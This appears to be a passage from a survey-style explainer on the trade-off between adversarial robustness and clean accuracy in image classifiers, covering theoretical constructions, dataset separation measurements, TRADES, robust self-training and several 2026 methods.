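| 1/255 | 93.09% | 69.83% | 60.23% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 66.11% | 58.17% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 61.08% | 55.44% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 55.62% | 51.50% | 43.10% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 1/255 achieves nearly half the robust accuracy of training at 8/255 and reduces clean accuracy by less than a fifth as much. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points and adds only 6.5 points of robust accuracy.

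This roughly matches the gradient-splitting argument, in which accuracy falls steeply only when robustness is excessive. But if the sensitivity that training removes first were entirely useless, removing it would not lower accuracy at all. Training with the smallest budget lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100.

Adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy less for text than for images. Hou and Liu trained BERT, a language model, to sort news articles by topic and attacked it by substituting words. Under the loosest limit on substitutions, their strongest adversarial training raised accuracy against the attack from 7.9% to 23.3%, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. The gain in robustness was also modest, so this result is not directly comparable with those for images.

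### A task in which the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a task that no classifier can solve both very accurately and robustly, even with unlimited data. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two sorts of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise.
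- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time, although each feature moves by only a small fraction of its natural variation.

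According to the theorem, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against this attack. Clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature points to one class while their weak features point to the other. For example, the strong feature is 1 and the weak features look like those of class −1 in 5% of class −1 inputs without an attack, and in 95% of class 1 inputs under attack. If a classifier predicts 1 on such inputs, it gains 19 times as much robust accuracy as it loses in clean accuracy. If it predicts −1, it gains clean accuracy but loses 19 times as much robust accuracy.

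Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the solution a linear classifier finds depends on how it is trained. With slightly more informative weak features, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training gives 95% for both. They also found that linear models trained on MNIST without adversarial examples were somewhat robust when they used only the pixels that correlate well with the label. Adding the other pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

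This is the simplest form of the non-robust features account. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still gives that account as a leading explanation of the trade-off. It differs from the geometric explanation because the data here vary in every direction and every feature carries some information about the label. The sensitivity that adversarial training removes is therefore useful, and none of it is off-manifold.

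### Does the attack change the correct answer?

Stutz and colleagues object that the perturbations in this task are not proper adversarial examples, because they can change which label is most probable. In the example with 10,000 weak features, Bayes' rule gives odds of more than three million to one that a typical attacked input belongs to the other class, even though its strong feature still indicates the original one. A classifier is therefore right to change its prediction for such an input.

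If an attack counts only when it leaves the most probable label unchanged, the Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples on the data distribution, because it always chooses that label. The most accurate classifier is then also perfectly robust, so this definition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The theorem still holds because it uses the standard measure of robust accuracy, which scores predictions against the original label even if the attack changes which label is most probable.

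For photographs, the disagreement is about who decides the correct label. A person sees no difference after a change of 8/255, so they would keep the same label. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a classifier limited to the patterns people use would lose accuracy on those benchmarks.

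Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured whether real image classes are close enough for accuracy and robustness to conflict. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can make two images identical only if they differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value. They searched for the closest pairs of images with different labels in datasets including Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

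| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets. In all four datasets, the classes are more than 2ε apart.

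Yang and colleagues then prove that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust when the classes are separated. Suppose a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image that moves by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its label does not change. The weak features of Tsipras and colleagues do not meet this condition, because the two classes' normal distributions overlap everywhere.

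The result is evidence against an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy on these benchmarks, but it is weaker than it looks. A single very different pixel can put two similar-looking photographs far apart in ℓ∞ distance. A finite sample may also miss the closest pairs, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, though they argue that such pairs must be too rare to matter on the test sets. Their classifier also needs the distance to every image that a class *could* contain, and nobody knows those distances. A robust and accurate classifier probably exists for these datasets, but that doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

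### Are the models too simple?

A robust classifier might exist but be more complicated than an accurate one. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves this for one task. The label is 1 or −1, and each of n input coordinates independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The attacker can move every coordinate by 0.5.

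With n = 100,000, the sum of the coordinates is typically about 2,000 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 316. A linear classifier that uses the sum is almost never wrong on clean inputs, and random noise hardly affects it. But the attacker can move the sum by 50,000. Rounding every coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 before adding them cancels the attack, so an accurate and robust classifier exists, but it is not linear.

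Nakkiran proves a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy among linear classifiers that add up some of the coordinates. A classifier that uses one coordinate is right 51% of the time with or without the attack. One that adds up 101 coordinates is right about 58% of the time on clean inputs, but under attack it is right only if more than three quarters of those coordinates match the label, which almost never happens.

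Rounding is an easy repair, so Nakkiran adds a task that has no easy repair. The first coordinate encodes the label as a value small enough for the attacker to erase. The other coordinates also determine the label, but only through a function that takes exponentially long to compute. An ordinary classifier uses the first coordinate, but a robust one has to compute that function.

Nakkiran's first task fits the geometric explanation better than the task used by Tsipras and colleagues. The data occupy only the corners of a cube, where every coordinate is 1 or −1, and any allowed perturbation moves a point off the corners without making its original label ambiguous. All the fragility is therefore away from the data. Removing it still lowers accuracy, because a linear classifier uses the same weights on the data and away from them. The splitting argument assumes that a model can change its behavior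 away from the data without changing it on the data, which is not true here.

Some evidence from MNIST suggests that larger networks lose less clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks with the strongest TRADES setting they tried. The smaller network's clean accuracy fell from 99.20% to 97.54%, while the larger network's rose slightly, from 99.51% to 99.59%. In Hou and Liu's experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 lowered a WideResNet's clean accuracy by 9.0 points, compared with 11.0 for the smaller ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet, though, the larger network lost more (10.0 points against 8.9).

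On CIFAR-10, networks are already flexible enough to fit the perturbed training images, so network size is not the main reason adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of training images when clean and about 93% under attack. On test images, it classified 83.51% correctly when clean and 43.51% under attack. Ordinary training gave clean accuracy of 100% on training images and 93.81% on test images. Adversarial training therefore reduced clean test accuracy by 10.3 points but clean training accuracy by only 0.2.

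### Is there too little data?

A network that fits its training images but fails on new ones might need more data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how adding perturbed examples to the training data can make a model less accurate, even when every label is correct and a perfect model exists.

Their example is a linear regression with three weights. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which fixes the third weight and leaves the other two undetermined. Training picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets both to zero. Suppose the true values of these two weights are 1 and 0. Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its true target, 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs have 0.5 in the first two places. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second, which was correct, wrong.

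Whether the added inputs help depends on how the data vary. If the variance is 1 in both directions, they reduce the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5, but if the variance in the second direction is 10, they raise it from 1 to 2.75. The error rises because choosing the smallest weights treats all directions alike, while the data vary more in some directions than in others. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the added inputs cannot increase the error if the data vary equally in every direction, or if the training and added inputs together span the whole space.

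*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows the same effect by fitting a curve. The true function is a staircase, and most of the data lie where a straight line crosses the steps. An ordinary model learns the line from a few points and predicts well. A robust model must also be flat around each training point, and with few points this makes the curve fit poorly elsewhere. This disadvantage shrinks with more training points.

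Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy lost to ℓ∞ adversarial training shrank as they enlarged the training set, and they suggest that the loss could disappear with unlimited data. Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training needs 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the same clean accuracy, which also fits this explanation.

Tsipras and colleagues seem to report the opposite. In their experiments with ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when they had many. Both patterns could occur, at different amounts of data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues in which the clean accuracy lost by training against a weak attack first grows with the amount of data, then shrinks to zero. When the attack is strong enough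 to change the true label, the loss remains even with unlimited data.

The distance bounds on decision boundaries agree with the result for weak attacks, since a boundary that moves only slightly should reduce accuracy very little. Neither result shows whether 8/255 is a small perturbation for photographs.

### Which directions cost accuracy?

More data would not necessarily recover all the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Tanner and colleagues calculate the exact clean and adversarial error of linear classifiers in the limit where the numbers of inputs and dimensions grow in a fixed ratio. A fixed vector of "teacher" weights generates the labels, sometimes with noise. The data, the attack and the training perturbations can each be larger in some directions than in others.

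As in Bungert and colleagues' identity, the adversarial error is the clean error plus a term for correctly classified inputs within the attacker's reach, here called the boundary error. Without label noise, the clean error is

arccos(ϑ)/π,

where ϑ is the cosine between the learned and the teacher weights, measured in the geometry of the data. A cosine of 0.99 gives an error of 4.5%, and a cosine of 0.95 gives 10.1%. For a fixed attack strength, the boundary error *rises* with the cosine, so closer agreement with the teacher improves one error and worsens the other.

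Tanner and colleagues then concentrate the attack and the matching defence on particular directions. If these are, on average, at right angles to the teacher weights, strong enough adversarial training reduces the boundary error to zero, so the adversarial error equals the clean error and the model loses no accuracy. If the directions line up with the teacher weights, defending them lowers accuracy, and the adversarial error is lowest at one particular training strength, which must be found by trial.

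This makes the geometric explanation more precise. A classifier can become robust in off-manifold directions without losing clean accuracy, and the same is true for the on-manifold variation that Srinivas and colleagues call the distractor. The data model has no manifold in the strict sense, because its data vary in every direction, so whether robustness in a direction reduces clean accuracy depends on how that direction relates to the label.

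Low-variance directions that help to predict the label are the difficult case. Tanner and colleagues study data with a high-variance and a low-variance block of features. With plenty of data, shifting protection towards the low-variance block increases the clean error but reduces the boundary error, and for weak attacks the total error falls. Protecting all directions equally also works well, because the high-variance features have wide margins and the perturbations mostly affect the low-variance ones.

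When all features are of one type, however, adversarial training with enough data changes neither the clean nor the adversarial error, whatever the training budget. Its benefit and the lasting loss of clean accuracy both depend on the data varying more in some directions than in others.

### TRADES and the choice of a compromise

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to accept less robustness. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes that choice explicit. As set out in *SORA* (2026), it minimises

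E[ L(f(x), y) + β max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. The weight β sets the exchange rate between them, and its usual value on CIFAR-10 is 6. The two terms are smooth counterparts of the clean error and the boundary error.

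TRADES mostly shifts the balance between clean accuracy and robustness rather than removing the trade-off. Hou and Liu compared a strong and a weak setting of TRADES on CIFAR-10. The strong setting gave 81.92% clean accuracy and 41.50% accuracy under PGD attack at 8/255, while the weak setting gave 91.49% and 3.31%. Plain adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 did better than the weak setting on both measures, with 93.09% and 20.50%.

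### Adding real or generated images

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because there is too little data, more images should reduce the drop, even without labels. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with robust self-training. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 more images, and then trained a second network adversarially on both sets. The table gives a WideResNet's accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

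| Training method | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Consistency under attack only | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Adding half a million images raises both clean and robust accuracy, so the improvement can't come from trading one for the other. The extra images also help ordinary training, so the fair comparison is with ordinary self-training. Measured that way, the loss of clean accuracy falls from 7.9 points to 4.6 for PGD training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. A shortage of data therefore explains a good part of the loss, but more than half of it remains even with the extra images.

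The last row of the table shows that the extra images alone are not enough to keep clean accuracy high. The method in that row uses them only to make predictions stable under attack, ignoring the labels from the ordinary network, and it has the lowest clean accuracy.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training eliminates the loss of clean accuracy. The extra inputs keep the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's, most strictly in the directions where the data vary most. This corrects the rule that treated all directions alike. In this setting, better knowledge of the shape of the data therefore removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy.

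Making a network robust to some kinds of image change does not lower its clean accuracy, even without extra images. Training a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised its clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Rotated photographs still look plausible, so this is consistent with the finding that on-manifold adversarial training improves accuracy.

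Generative models are another source of training images. Generated images can fill gaps between the real ones, but they can also reproduce the model's errors about the shape of the data. VanillaBench includes models trained on images from diffusion models. The mean clean accuracy of its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models was 87.50% for those published in 2022, 93.16% for 2023 and 91.42% for 2024. Network sizes and training methods also changed over those years, so we can't tell from these averages how much the generated images contributed.

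Better use of the existing data also helps. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on SVHN, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the same method's clean accuracy by only 0.9 points and its robust accuracy by 2.4. Dropout adds no information about the task, so these gains suggest that part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from ordinary overfitting.

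### Methods from 2026

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training perturbations for these images hardly changed robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening them for the other images greatly reduced robustness.

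Their method uses smaller perturbations for images near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. The network's prediction for this blended image should match its predictions for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. They believe this keeps the network's internal representation consistent with its input.

The method of Wang and colleagues slightly improves both clean accuracy and robustness. Adding it to ReBAT, one of the strongest earlier methods, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.13% to 56.92% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.60% to 28.08%. The experiment with boundary images suggests that part of the loss in clean accuracy does not improve robustness. Unlearnable perturbations, a shortage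 of similar images and a real conflict between the classes could each produce this result, and the experiment doesn't show which is responsible.

Hou and Liu train one network across several perturbation budgets and give it the budget as an extra input, which rescales and shifts the activations in its layers and adds 4.6% to its parameters. With the budget set to 8/255, the network gets 87.44% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.16% under attack, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for ordinary adversarial training. Training on random budgets without the extra input gave 87.59% clean accuracy and 39.21% under attack. So at least 3 points of the usual loss in clean accuracy can be avoided without new data, and a conflict between accuracy and robustness built into the images could not explain that part of the loss.

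The same network scores 93.85% on clean images when set for a budget of zero, but 11.68% under attack at that setting. It can't have high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy at the same setting, so whoever chooses the setting has to know in advance whether an attack is coming. The model closest to ordinary accuracy among VanillaBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entries, 4.27 points below the best, also combines two kinds of behaviour, by mixing a robust classifier with a non-robust one. Hou and Liu's method is not reliable everywhere. For a WideResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy at 8/255 was 21.82%, compared with 39.61% for ordinary adversarial training.

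Outside classification, the loss of clean accuracy that comes with moderate robustness can be reduced much further. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tests networks that recognise a place by finding a matching photograph, and scores them by how often the first match is right. With plain adversarial training, one network lost 9.5 points on clean images after three epochs. Its best score under attack with a clean loss of at most 10 points was 21.7%. The new method reached 47.3% with a loss of 4.6 points. Plain training overtook it only after losing 14.3 points, and then went on to reach 56.1%, so the highest robustness still came with the largest loss of clean accuracy.
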